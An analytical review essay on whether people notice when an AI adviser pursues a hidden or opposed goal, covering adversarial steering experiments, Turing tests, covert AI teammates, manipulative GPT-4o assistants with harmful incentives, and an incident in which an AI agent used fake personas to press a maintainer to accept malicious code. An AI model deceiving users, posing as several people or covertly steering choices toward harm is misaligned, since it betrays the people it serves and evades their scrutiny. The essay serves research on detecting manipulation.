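A user can detect an opposed goal sooner if she records who gained from each mistake. Suppose 10% of an honest adviser's advice is wrong in a sponsor's favour and 10% is wrong in some other way. The subtle opponent makes the same errors, plus another 5% that all favour the sponsor. Recording the direction of each error reduces the number of pieces of advice she needs to reach even odds from 400 to about 240. That is still a lot, and she has to know who the sponsor is. She would also mistake incompetence that happens to favour the sponsor for an opposed goal, so changing the sponsor remains the stronger test.

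### Adversaries that learned to steer people

The arithmetic shows that an opponent could hide in principle. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that learned to steer people's choices within strict limits. They first trained a neural network to predict how people choose, using records of people playing simple games without an adversary. They then let a second program, the adversary, practise on this simulated player until it learned how to elicit the behaviour it was rewarded for. Finally, they tested the adversary on people recruited online.

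In the first game, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary's task was to make them prefer one square, the target. Before each choice, it set which squares, if any, would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. Even so, the 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if equal rewards led to equal choices.

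The adversary did this mainly through timing. It placed the target's rewards on turns when the participant was likely to choose the target, and the other square's rewards on turns when the participant was unlikely to choose that square. Participants saw only the result of the square they picked, so they missed most of the other square's rewards, and preferring the target was a sensible response to what they had experienced.

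These tactics were specific to human players. When Dezfouli and colleagues tried the same adversary on a standard learning algorithm, the algorithm chose the target only about 55% of the time. The game comes from *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein), which launched a contest between quantitative models and qualitative psychological principles as ways of influencing choice. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that the quantitative approach was the most successful.

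The second game tested self-control. Participants had to press a key when they saw one shape, which appeared on 90% of 350 turns, and not press it when they saw another. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it did not respond to individual players. The 139 people who faced its sequence made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw the shapes in random order. That is about 23% more, but only about two extra errors per person.

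In the third game, participants acted as investors for ten rounds. Each round they received 20 units and could pay any amount to a trustee. The researchers tripled that amount, and the trustee could return any portion of it. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries to play the trustee, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal. The first earned significantly more than a trustee that made random repayments, and the second left a smaller gap between the players' earnings.

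The selfish trustee repaid generously at first. When people invested very little, it sometimes returned 75% of the tripled sum, more than twice what they had put in. Once they invested more, it cut its repayments sharply, and in the last round it returned nothing. The fair trustee also repaid small investments generously in the early rounds. An investor who received a large repayment in round two therefore had little evidence about which trustee she was facing, and she had lost much of her money by the time the difference was clear.

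The three games differ in how far the adversary's goal was opposed to the participant's. The goals were clearly opposed in the game where the adversary was rewarded for people's errors. In the game with the squares, participants wanted smiling faces, and it isn't obvious that choosing the target more often reduced the number they got. In the third game, the fair trustee used the same steering method to produce an even split.

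The experiments do not show whether any participants suspected that something was steering them, and neither the paper nor the *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* reports asking them. Dezfouli and colleagues write that the adversary used up the other square's rewards without participants noticing, but this follows from the rules of the game, which hid those rewards. Some participants may have suspected a trick and kept choosing the target because it earned them rewards.

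The researchers could have found out by asking each player at the end whether the rewards had depended on their choices, and asking the same of players whose rewards followed a fixed random schedule. The share of the second group who said yes would have been the false alarm rate.

Someone who could see the full reward schedule could detect the adversary much more easily than the players could. If the rewards had been set independently of people's choices, a participant who picked the other square 30% of the time should have collected about 30% of its 25 rewards, or seven or eight. A much lower number in game after game would reveal the adversary. George, Iyer and colleagues argue in *Attractor Inversion* that no practical method yet exists for detecting whether a system that controls rewards is using them to steer people covertly, and they propose a framework for auditing such systems. Such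 an audit relies on records of what the system offered and withheld, which the person making the choices never sees.

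## Does knowing it is a machine reveal its aim?

Knowing that a system is a machine does not tell a user whose interests it serves, because machines and people do not differ reliably in this respect. A travel website's assistant may rank flights by price or by commission, and a human travel agent may earn commission too. Users may still ask whether they are dealing with a machine, because they rarely have the records needed to audit a system and this question seems easier to answer.

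Some laws also focus on identity. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers can meet that requirement without disclosing who profits from the system's advice, which other rules cover, such as those on advertising. California's 2018 bot law connects identity with purpose more closely, by forbidding the use of a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote.

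Learning that an adviser is a machine should change a user's suspicions only if the share of machines differs between opposed advisers and the rest. On a website where every adviser is a chatbot, learning that one of them is a machine doesn't change the odds that it is opposed. But suppose machines run 40% of the opposed accounts on a discussion forum and 10% of the others. Learning that a machine runs an account then multiplies the odds that the account is opposed by 4. If 5% of all accounts are opposed, the probability rises from 5% to about 17%, so the account is still probably not opposed.

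### Telling language models from people

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the best-known recent Turing test, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They used the three-party version, in which a judge chats by text with two hidden partners at the same time, as PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains. One partner was a person and the other a program, and after five minutes the judge had to pick the person. The 284 participants were students and people recruited online. Jones and Bergen told some of the models to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

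| Program | How often judges picked it as the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

Judges who guessed at random would have mistaken each program for the human half the time. When GPT-4.5 played the character, they made that mistake nearly three times in four. The judges must have been responding to some real difference between the model and the people, but they took it as a sign that the model was the human.

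People did better in an earlier, simpler game described in *Who are you?* (2026). More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model, then said which it was. They were right in 68% of all games but only 60% of games against a bot, so their hit rate for detecting bots was 60% and their false alarm rate, the share of people they mistook for bots, was below 32%. *Who are you?* also notes that Turing's figure of 70% correct identification after five minutes, often mistaken for the test's pass mark, was a prediction about machines around the year 2000.

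*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model has passed in Finnish as well. In that experiment, run in May 2026, judges sent written questions to a person and a model, saw the two answers side by side and chose the one they thought was human. Only 36 people completed it. Researchers often count it as a pass when judges do no better than chance, and a small test can easily produce that result even if judges have some ability to tell the person from the model.

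### What judges look for

Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk or asked about feelings, opinions and experiences. When they explained their choices, they cited the partner's writing style and the flow of the conversation more often than the partner's knowledge or reasoning.

These cues help people identify programs that write stiffly, but a program can change its style on instruction. Jones and Bergen told two versions of GPT-4.5 to convince judges that they were human, and told one of them to play a character as well. Judges took the version playing a character for the person twice as often, although both versions had the same goal.

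Social fluency is poor evidence of a system's goal for the same reason. A company that wants its assistant to sell expensive flights can make it chatty or formal, and so can a company that wants its assistant to find the cheapest ones. If people come to trust one manner more than others, anyone building a system with an opposed goal has a reason to give it that manner, which makes the manner even weaker evidence.

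In the Turing test, the judge tries to identify the person and the program tries to prevent it, so a judge who identifies the machine has also identified the party with the opposed goal. *RogueAI* (2026) proposes a test that separates recognizing a machine from recognizing its goal. The judge talks to two language models, knowing that both are machines, and has to say which one has instructions to deceive within a set scenario. Knowing that they are machines doesn't help the judge choose between them. The task is still easier than a user's, because the judge knows that exactly one of the two is a deceiver.

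### Undisclosed teammates

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) studied people who, unlike judges in a Turing test, had no reason to look for a machine. They analysed data from 905 people who were recruited online and randomly placed in teams of three, with zero, one or two AI members.

Participants did a task alone, discussed it with their team in a ten-minute text chat, and then did it alone again. Each team had one of three tasks: ranking salvaged items by usefulness after a crash in a freezing wilderness, deciding how a driverless car should weigh its passenger's life against those of pedestrians, or inventing a film plot.

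Yan and colleagues did not tell participants that a teammate might be an AI. Everyone appeared in the chat as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The AIs checked the conversation about every 25 seconds and posted a message roughly half the time. They wrote casually, made occasional small mistakes and had instructions not to reveal that they were AIs. Supportive AIs encouraged the others and looked for agreement, while contrarian AIs questioned assumptions and argued the other side. The researchers designed both kinds to be constructive and stay on task.

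Afterwards, participants said whether they thought each teammate was a human or an AI, or said they were not sure. The figures marked "about" were calculated from the others.

| | Judged to be an AI | Judged to be human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI teammates | 30.8% | about 52% | about 17% |
| Human teammates | 27.6% | 55.8% | about 17% |

The hit rate was about three points higher than the false alarm rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging by the group sizes, about half of all teammates were AIs, so when participants called a teammate an AI, they were right only about 52% of the time. They answered from memory, and the question may never have occurred to them during the chat. The result shows how little people noticed without prompting, and they might do better if they knew what to look for.

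The AIs still affected their teams. Yan and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up or make mistakes without suffering for it. Two raters who didn't know which teams included AIs scored the quality of the discussions. The table shows how much teams with AIs differed from all-human teams, in standard deviations.

| Team | Psychological safety | Discussion quality |
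|---|---|---|
| Two people, one contrarian AI | −0.67 | −0.86 |
| One person, two contrarian AIs | −0.88 | not significant |
| Two people, one supportive AI | +0.15 (not significant) | +0.59 |

No kind of AI teammate had a significant effect on how satisfied people were with the teamwork.

These figures may come from only one of the three tasks. For the teams with one contrarian AI, the published degrees of freedom, which roughly reflect the number of teams compared, are 64 for safety and 67 for discussion quality. A single task would give about that many, and all three together about three times as many. The effects are substantial either way, but it is less certain that they hold for every kind of discussion.

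### What the team members missed

Yan and colleagues interpret the results as a dissociation between influence and awareness, which they call the "social blindspot". But the participants' judgements show only that they did not recognise the teammate as an AI. They almost certainly noticed its manner, since the supportive AIs scored more than a standard deviation higher than the contrarian ones on positive tone. Someone can be fully aware that a teammate is making the discussion unpleasant and still believe that the teammate is a person. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought a teammate was trying to do or whether the teammate had affected them.

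The effects were similar after adjusting for how well each participant told AIs from people. However, each participant judged only two teammates, so the detection score is very noisy, and it also depends on the makeup of the team. Under the published formula, someone who takes everyone for human scores 0.33 in an all-human team and −0.33 in a team with two AIs, though she is equally credulous in both. Adjusting for this score therefore can't establish that awareness makes no difference.

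An AI can disagree with people without opposing their goals. In the survival task, people who worked with another person and a contrarian AI improved their rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human teams did. Perhaps the AI's questions made them reconsider their mistakes. If they wanted a good ranking, the contrarian AI helped them get one. People with two supportive AIs also improved by 0.62 standard deviations more than those in all-human teams, so disagreement was not the only thing that helped.

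None of the AIs aimed to make the rankings worse, so the experiment doesn't measure whether people notice an opposed goal. An AI with that goal could pursue it pleasantly by praising every error.

One item in the safety questionnaire comes close to measuring whether participants thought a teammate's goal was opposed to theirs. They rated how accurate it was that no one on their team would deliberately undermine their efforts. The published average, 5.25 out of 7, combines all the teams. Comparing teams with contrarian AIs to teams with supportive ones would show whether people mistake disagreement for a hostile goal.

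### Do labels help?

Yan and colleagues also conclude that disclosure alone is not enough. They may be right, but they did not test this, because they told participants about the AIs only after the experiment.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

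People may have changed their minds for good reasons, so this does not mean that they failed to protect themselves. The labels also gave no information about the message's purpose. A label naming a sponsor who would profit from the policy would have given readers a reason to check the message for omissions. Such a label differs from both a notice that the writer is a machine and a warning that a message uses manipulative techniques.

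In another experiment, knowing that the other player was a machine changed people's behaviour for the worse. Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* describes this 2019 work by Talal Rahwan and colleagues. Pairs played a game in which both players repeatedly chose, at the same time, whether to cooperate or betray each other. A player can gain in the short term by betraying a cooperative partner, but over many rounds both earn more if they keep cooperating.

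A program that posed as a person was better than people at getting its partners to cooperate. When it played openly as a bot, its partners cooperated less than they did with other people, although its strategy would have benefited both sides. The program played 50 rounds against each of at least 150 people in each condition. Telling players that, according to the data, they would do better if they treated the bot as a human had no effect.

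Rahwan attributes the result to prejudice against machines. Players may have expected the bot to betray them, in which case the label misled them about its goal. But they may equally have expected it to cooperate and felt no guilt about taking advantage of it.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by asking players what they expect their partner to do. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues did so in *Algorithm Exploitation* (2021), using similar games. People expected AIs to be about as cooperative as humans, but were less willing to cooperate in return. If Rahwan's players thought the same way, the label changed how they treated their partner without changing their view of its aim.

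### The maintainer who refused

Labels also depend on the honesty of whoever attaches them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an AI agent that pretended to be several people while trying to get harmful code into a real open-source project. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, was working on a cybersecurity challenge. It used the false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

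AISI reports that the maintainer caught the malicious code, but not what the maintainer thought about its author. Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* adds that the maintainer gave "security reasons" for the refusal and could not be reached for comment. Security is a sufficient reason to reject a change, whoever proposed it and for whatever purpose. The evidence therefore shows that the maintainer recognised a bad request, but not whether they recognised that the contributor was a machine or that it had a harmful aim.

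Another person involved, a computer science student named Sinan Can Demir, had noticed the code and posted a public warning. The agent used two accounts to insist that he was mistaken. Demir told Reuters that their arguments made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly, but he checked his suspicion with a chatbot and stood by it, believing that he had caught a human hacker.

Demir was right that someone was trying to get harmful code accepted, but he mistook the AI agent for a human. He took the deception as a sign that it was human, because he didn't think an AI could lie to real developers. People who moved with the virtual hand also often recognised its goal but misjudged whether it was human. Demir was probably wrong about the motive too. AISI explains that the agent acted to complete its task, and that no one had instructed it to deceive anybody. The code would have harmed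 the project whatever the motive.

Knowing that one AI agent ran both accounts would have exposed the false support for the change. Two people who independently vouch for a change provide some evidence that it is safe, but a second account run by the same agent adds none. Someone would still have had to examine the code to tell whether the change was harmful, because an AI can also propose a harmless change.

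A single case can't show how often people stop such attempts or how often the maintainer rejects harmless changes. AISI had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test, and it reports that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

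## Do users notice an AI adviser's harmful hidden aim?

The maintainer who refused the harmful code could examine it before deciding, but someone who asks a chatbot which fitness tracker to buy, or what to do after a quarrel with a friend, has little to examine except the chatbot's arguments. Researchers have studied this situation by giving people an assistant with a hidden aim. They have mostly measured how much the assistant changed people's opinions or choices, and less often whether anyone noticed what it was doing.

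### An assistant with instructions to harm

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make choices for an imaginary user. About half chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The others chose how to handle emotional problems: low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

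Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the purchase scenarios, one harmful option resembled a scam, available only by pre-order and with few or no reviews. Another exceeded the user's needs and budget, and the third looked cheap but required a subscription that would eventually cost more than the user could afford. In the emotional scenarios, the good option was to take steps to deal with the problem, and the harmful ones were to avoid it, to vent without trying to solve anything, or to blame oneself.

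Participants rated every option from 1 to 10, chatted with an assistant for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. Each participant used one of three assistants, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and given the participant's personality scores. The neutral assistant had instructions to serve the user. The other two had goals opposed to the user's. The covertly manipulative one could earn 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and nothing for the good one. The third had the same incentives and a list of eleven psychological strategies, such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

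The researchers treated the highest-rated option as the participant's choice. In the table, "moved to a harmful option" includes people who switched from one harmful option to another. The figures for people who finished on the good option are the sum of those who moved to it and those who stayed with it.

| | Neutral | Covertly manipulative | With strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
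| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: finished on the good option | about 48% | about 15% | about 16% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional: finished on the good option | about 66% | about 37% | about 40% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 62.3% for the covertly manipulative assistant and 35.8% for the neutral one. Either way, the assistant's instructions made a large difference. The main tests treat each participant's three choices as if they came from different people, but a second analysis that accounted for the repeated choices found the same effect.

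The choices were hypothetical, and nobody spent money or had to face the friend, so the experiment measured influence on stated preferences rather than behaviour. People might check a product more carefully before paying for it themselves. They might also be easier to steer when they are actually upset, and the researchers excluded anyone with a current mental or physical illness.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are more susceptible to manipulation when making purchases than when dealing with emotional problems, perhaps because they trust an AI to be objective about purchases. However, even with the neutral assistant, people moved to harmful options more often for purchases than for emotional problems. The covertly manipulative assistant raised the rate of harmful moves by a similar amount in both cases, about 33 percentage points for purchases and 30 for emotional problems, so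 the purchases may just have been harder to judge.

A bad purchase is weak evidence that an assistant is manipulative. Even with the neutral assistant, about half of the purchasing decisions ended on a harmful option. Conversations with the covertly manipulative assistant moved users to a bad purchase about 2.2 times as often as conversations with the neutral one. A user who later learns that this happened to her should therefore roughly double her odds that the assistant was working against her. If 5% of assistants are manipulative, the probability rises to only about 10%.

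### Did the strategies help?

Giving the assistant the strategies did not clearly increase harm. For purchases, the assistant with the strategies produced slightly fewer harmful moves than the one without. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 14 points fewer to 11 points more, and it would be wider if it accounted for repeated choices by the same people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

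The study also didn't compare an assistant that used strategies with one that used none. Both manipulative assistants had instructions to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related weaknesses, then pick a strategy. GPT-4o had presumably learned plenty of sales talk from its training data, so a list of eleven strategies may have added little. It is still worrying that whoever deploys such an assistant needs only to give it an aim.

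The strategies it used also suggest that fact-checking would offer users little protection. When advising on purchases, the assistant with the list tried to associate the harmful option with pleasant feelings in 29.8% of its replies and diverted attention from drawbacks in 23.1%. It fabricated information as a strategy in only 3.9%. Other replies may also have contained false statements, but an assistant can steer users a lot by choosing what to emphasize.

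### What a good rating shows

Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. Sabour and colleagues take this as a sign that people were largely unaware of the assistants' aims. The researchers classified answers to two open questions, about whether the assistant was helpful and about overall impressions, and noted any mention of an ulterior motive or similar influence. They did not ask directly about hidden motives.

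| | Called the assistant helpful | Mentioned signs of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases: neutral | 97.5% | 0 of 40 people |
| Purchases: covertly manipulative | 86.8% | 5 of 38 |
| Purchases: with strategies | 78.9% | 11 of 38 |
| Emotional: neutral | 87.2% | 1 of 39 |
| Emotional: covertly manipulative | 86.5% | 3 of 37 |
| Emotional: with strategies | 75.6% | 4 of 41 |

The comments give a minimum for detection, since people can notice something without writing it down. Of the 154 people with a manipulative assistant, 23 (about 15%) volunteered a suspicion, compared with one of the 79 with the neutral assistant. People who speak up without prompting therefore seem to have good reason to. If only 5% of assistants were manipulative, about 38% of such suspicions would be correct at these rates, though the false alarm rate is very uncertain because it is based on one comment.

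The strategies may have made the assistant's influence easier to notice. For purchases, 11 people mentioned influence when the assistant had the strategies, and 5 did when it didn't. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance.

We can't infer from the helpfulness ratings how many people noticed the aim without knowing how noticing affects a rating. Suppose that, in the purchasing scenarios, people who noticed nothing called the covertly manipulative assistant helpful as often as people called the neutral one helpful. The manipulative assistant's rating would then be consistent with about 11% of people noticing the aim if none of those who noticed would call it helpful, about 22% if half would, and about 61% if 80% would.

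In the purchasing group whose assistant had the strategies, 11 of 38 people mentioned signs of influence, but only 8 did not call the assistant helpful, so at least 3 people mentioned signs of influence and still called it helpful. This isn't unreasonable, because a pushy assistant can still explain the options clearly. A traveller may find a travel agent's description of an airline useful while suspecting that the agent earns a commission from the airline.

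Participants may also have been polite, or may have rated the conversation rather than its outcome. They gave their ratings before they could experience the consequences of a bad choice and before the researchers explained which option was good. High approval after harmful advice makes it less likely that participants noticed the adviser's hidden aim, but researchers would have to ask them about that aim to find out.

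### Ratings before and after disclosure

Researchers can check whether people who rated an adviser's advice highly had noticed its hidden aim by revealing the aim and asking for the rating again, as Smith and colleagues did in their trial of a tool that points out manipulative tactics. If the second rating is much lower, people probably hadn't worked out the aim, since telling them what they already knew should change little. Annoyance at being tricked could also lower the rating, though.

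People's accounts after disclosure are a poor guide to what they had noticed before. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied scams in which a criminal builds an online romance before asking for money. For seven days, participants kept in contact with two partners, a person and a language model, who followed the same instructions. The study then measured how much participants trusted each partner and whether they agreed to download and try an app the partner suggested. Participants trusted the language model more.

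In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 20 of 22 participants correctly identified which partner was a language model after the researchers told them that one was. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so they must have noticed differences between the partners. The paper compares them to scam victims, who often recognise warning signs only after someone reveals the deception.

But the question after the reveal was also much easier. Participants knew that exactly one partner was a machine and only had to compare the two, whereas during the week they would have had to think of the possibility themselves. The question also only asked them to judge which partner was human, so a participant could pick out the machine without realising that the friendly messages had been leading up to a request.

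### Hidden incentives in everyday questions

In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, every manipulative assistant had a harmful aim. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) also included assistants with a hidden aim meant to benefit the user. This lets researchers separate users' reactions to being steered from their reactions to being steered toward harm.

The participants were 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who each chose an everyday question about money, work or study, health, relationships or digital privacy. For example, one person might ask whether to start investing, and another might say that they felt lonely and had nobody to talk to. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o, and then rated their agreement again. The statement for the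 investing question was that putting in more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of six versions of the assistant.

| | With the user's profile | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden incentive | Version 1 | Version 3 |
| Prosocial hidden incentive | Version 2 | Version 4 |
| No hidden incentive | Version 5 | Version 6 |

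The harmful incentives included making users dependent on the assistant, extracting personal data, selling things and encouraging work at the expense of well-being. The prosocial ones included promoting healthy coping and the user's autonomy. Versions 1 to 4 had instructions to conceal the incentive and could choose from a few manipulative tactics on each turn. The profile included the user's age, work, personality, moral values and life goals.

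Versions 2 and 4 therefore had a hidden objective, but it was not intended to oppose the user's goals. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, they risked process harm but were meant to produce a good outcome. Whether the outcome was good depends on the person, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. Nudging someone away from a choice they have thought through may be good for society but paternalistic towards them.

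### How far beliefs moved

Belief ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points. This figure combines all six versions and ignores the direction of each change, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation. It also includes considerable noise, because people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice. If each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the errors alone would produce an average change of about 5.6 points. The net change was small, at 0.148 standard deviations, or about three points.

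The direction of the changes is more informative. When the adviser had a harmful incentive, participants' odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice those of the comparison group. Doubling the odds less than doubles the probability, so Shen and colleagues overstate the effect when they describe these participants as twice as likely to move that way. If 30% of the comparison group moved towards the harmful belief, about 46% of the harmful-incentive group would have.

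A shift towards the "harmful" belief does not always mean that someone has been harmed. One of the statements is that AI can provide emotional support, and another is that AI tools in education can benefit learning. A sensible person could agree with either after a good conversation. The experiment measured influence on beliefs, but the harm depends on what people go on to do.

The paper does not report whether personalisation made the assistants more influential. Human raters who checked a sample of conversations confirmed that the personalised versions used the profiles. The researchers also asked other language models to predict participants' final ratings from the conversations, and adding the profiles did not consistently improve the predictions. Personalised arguments may or may not work better on the people who read them, since this test measured only how well the models could predict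 the ratings.

Shen and colleagues also used GPT-4o to apply earlier methods for detecting manipulation in text. The resulting scores had almost no correlation with the size of participants' belief changes, except for a general persuasiveness rating, which correlated weakly (0.14). Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that more manipulative tactics did not mean more influence. However, Shen and colleagues' analysis ignores the direction of belief changes, so someone put off by a sales pitch counts the same as someone equally persuaded by it. Together with the noise in the ratings, this would hide much of any real relationship.

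### The unanswered questions about intent

Shen and colleagues asked participants the questions that Sabour and colleagues had left out. After the conversation but before disclosure, participants rated how much they trusted the assistant's intentions, whether it had been pushing them towards a harmful decision and, separately, towards a beneficial one. They also rated how manipulative it was, meaning that it had a hidden incentive.

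These questions could separate several things that other studies combine. People who notice only the steering should rate versions 1 to 4 as more manipulative than versions 5 and 6, but should not rate versions 1 and 3 as more harmful than versions 2 and 4. People who recognise the aim should see versions 1 and 3 as steering them towards something harmful and versions 2 and 4 as steering them towards something good. The answers about versions 5 and 6 would show how often people accuse an assistant that has no hidden incentive.

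The first version of the paper does not report the answers to these questions. After revealing the incentive, the researchers asked only whether it was morally wrong, so they cannot compare participants' trust in the assistant before and after disclosure. They have released their dataset, and if it includes the earlier answers, anyone could calculate the hit and false alarm rates.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

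In two studies of writing assistants, researchers did ask people whether they had noticed that the assistant's suggestions favoured one side of an argument. These assistants suggest how to continue a text rather than give advice.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, and 1,000 of them had help from a model whose suggestions favored one answer. Among those whose own opinion differed from the suggestions, 30% noticed the slant, and more than half agreed afterwards that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". People whose opinion matched the suggestions were less likely to notice the slant.

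We would expect this if people judge a text's balance by comparing it with their own opinions, because a slant they agree with looks like common sense. It is somewhat reassuring that people who disagreed with the model noticed its slant more often, since they are the ones it could lead away from their views, but most of them still did not notice it.

The wording of the question may have caused the study to undercount people who noticed that the suggestions were one-sided. Suggestions can be reasonable without being balanced, so someone who thought they were sensible but one-sided had no accurate answer to give. These figures also don't include a false alarm rate. To measure one, the researchers would have needed to ask the same question about an assistant that suggested arguments for both sides.

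*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* also asked participants whether the assistant had inspired or changed their arguments. Only about 20% of those who disagreed with the model believed it had influenced them, while those who agreed with it were more likely to say it had. Perhaps people find it easier to credit an assistant with improving an argument they already accept than to admit it changed their mind.

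The experiment can establish influence on the group as a whole by comparing people who had different assistants. It can't show which individuals changed, because nobody knows what each person would have written alone, so the people who denied any influence may have been right. For example, if a model changed one person's opinion completely and left four others untouched, the average would move, but those four would be correct to deny any influence.

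*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. People wrote about social issues while an assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions, and the opinions they expressed afterwards moved towards the assistant's position. Most were unaware of the bias. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, most participants called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

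In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift.

The result may be evidence that people can know about a slant and still not resist it. This interpretation requires that the warned participants believed the warning, recognised the slant when they saw it, and knew how much to correct for it. Someone who learns that a kitchen scale is inaccurate still cannot work out the true weight without knowing the size of the error.

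These experiments measured whether people notice an assistant's bias and its influence on them, which is close to detecting an opposed goal but not the same. An opinionated assistant's goal conflicts with the user's when the user wants a post to express their own view, or wants to make up their mind without pressure. A user who wants to finish the post quickly may welcome fluent suggestions from either side of the issue.

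### Advertising inside the answers

A sponsor's interest is easier to define than an opinion. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested chatbots, based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, that put personalised advertisements in their replies. The chatbots mentioned the advertised products an average of 7.87 times per conversation.

In the four advertising groups, about 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. This gap makes sense because an ordinary chatbot also mentions brands when someone asks what to buy. A brand name is evidence of a commercial aim only if the user has reason to think an impartial assistant would have named something else or nothing.

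Two groups used a version with an icon that marked sponsored content. When the researchers asked directly, roughly half of the participants said they had not noticed it. Researchers who find no benefit from labelling should therefore check whether people noticed the label before concluding that the information was useless. Participants in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues also identified few of the promoted books, even with a warning and "Sponsored" labels.

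*Ads that Talk Back* also found that participants trusted GPT-4o and its advertisements more than GPT-3.5 Turbo and were more influenced by them. Some asked the chatbot follow-up questions about the advertised products, and a few thought such advertisements could be useful in some settings, such as a grocery shop's own chatbot. For those users, the sponsor's interests might not be opposed to their own.

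A user may see a product without realising that it is an advertisement, or realise that and still not think the advice has suffered. Users have recognised an opposed goal only if they judge that the assistant recommended a worse product because of the sponsor. A complete test of detection would measure these three stages separately.

### Comparing the outcome measures

The studies address different questions, even when their titles are similar. In the table, "detection" covers any measure of whether people noticed an aim, a slant or that a machine was involved.

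| | Detection | Trust or approval | Influence | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | Unprompted comments | Helpfulness and quality | Ratings of hypothetical options | Not measured |
| Shen and colleagues | Asked, but not reported | Asked, but not reported | Change in belief | Not measured |
| *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* | Balance of suggestions, awareness of influence | Same question about balance and reasonableness | Opinions after writing | Text that people wrote |
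| *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* | Awareness of bias and influence | Whether the assistant seemed reasonable | Opinions after writing | Writing task, but no later action |
| *Ads that Talk Back* | Products, advertising, sponsored icon | Trust in the chatbot | Participants' own accounts | Follow-up questions about products |
| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | Which partner was the machine, after a reveal | Trust in each partner | Not measured separately | Agreeing to try an app |

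Akbulut and colleagues measured behaviour with real consequences, so their study can show whether a model with a covert goal puts people at risk. They did not measure whether participants noticed that goal. The writing experiments can show whether people notice a slant, but the two findings together do not show that the people who acted had noticed nothing.

Sabour and colleagues came closest to measuring both whether people noticed a harmful aim and whether it influenced those same people. They know which participants mentioned signs of influence and which moved to a harmful option, but they don't report how the two were related. If the 23 suspicious participants moved to harmful options less often than the others, this would suggest that noticing helps. If they moved just as often, it would suggest that some people notice the pressure and give in anyway. But 23 people are too few to settle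 the question, and some might have become suspicious only after changing their minds.

The researchers could improve on this by asking about the assistant's aim partway through the conversation, before participants make their final choice. The question might make participants suspicious, so the researchers would need to skip it for half of them and compare the two groups' choices.

### Older models

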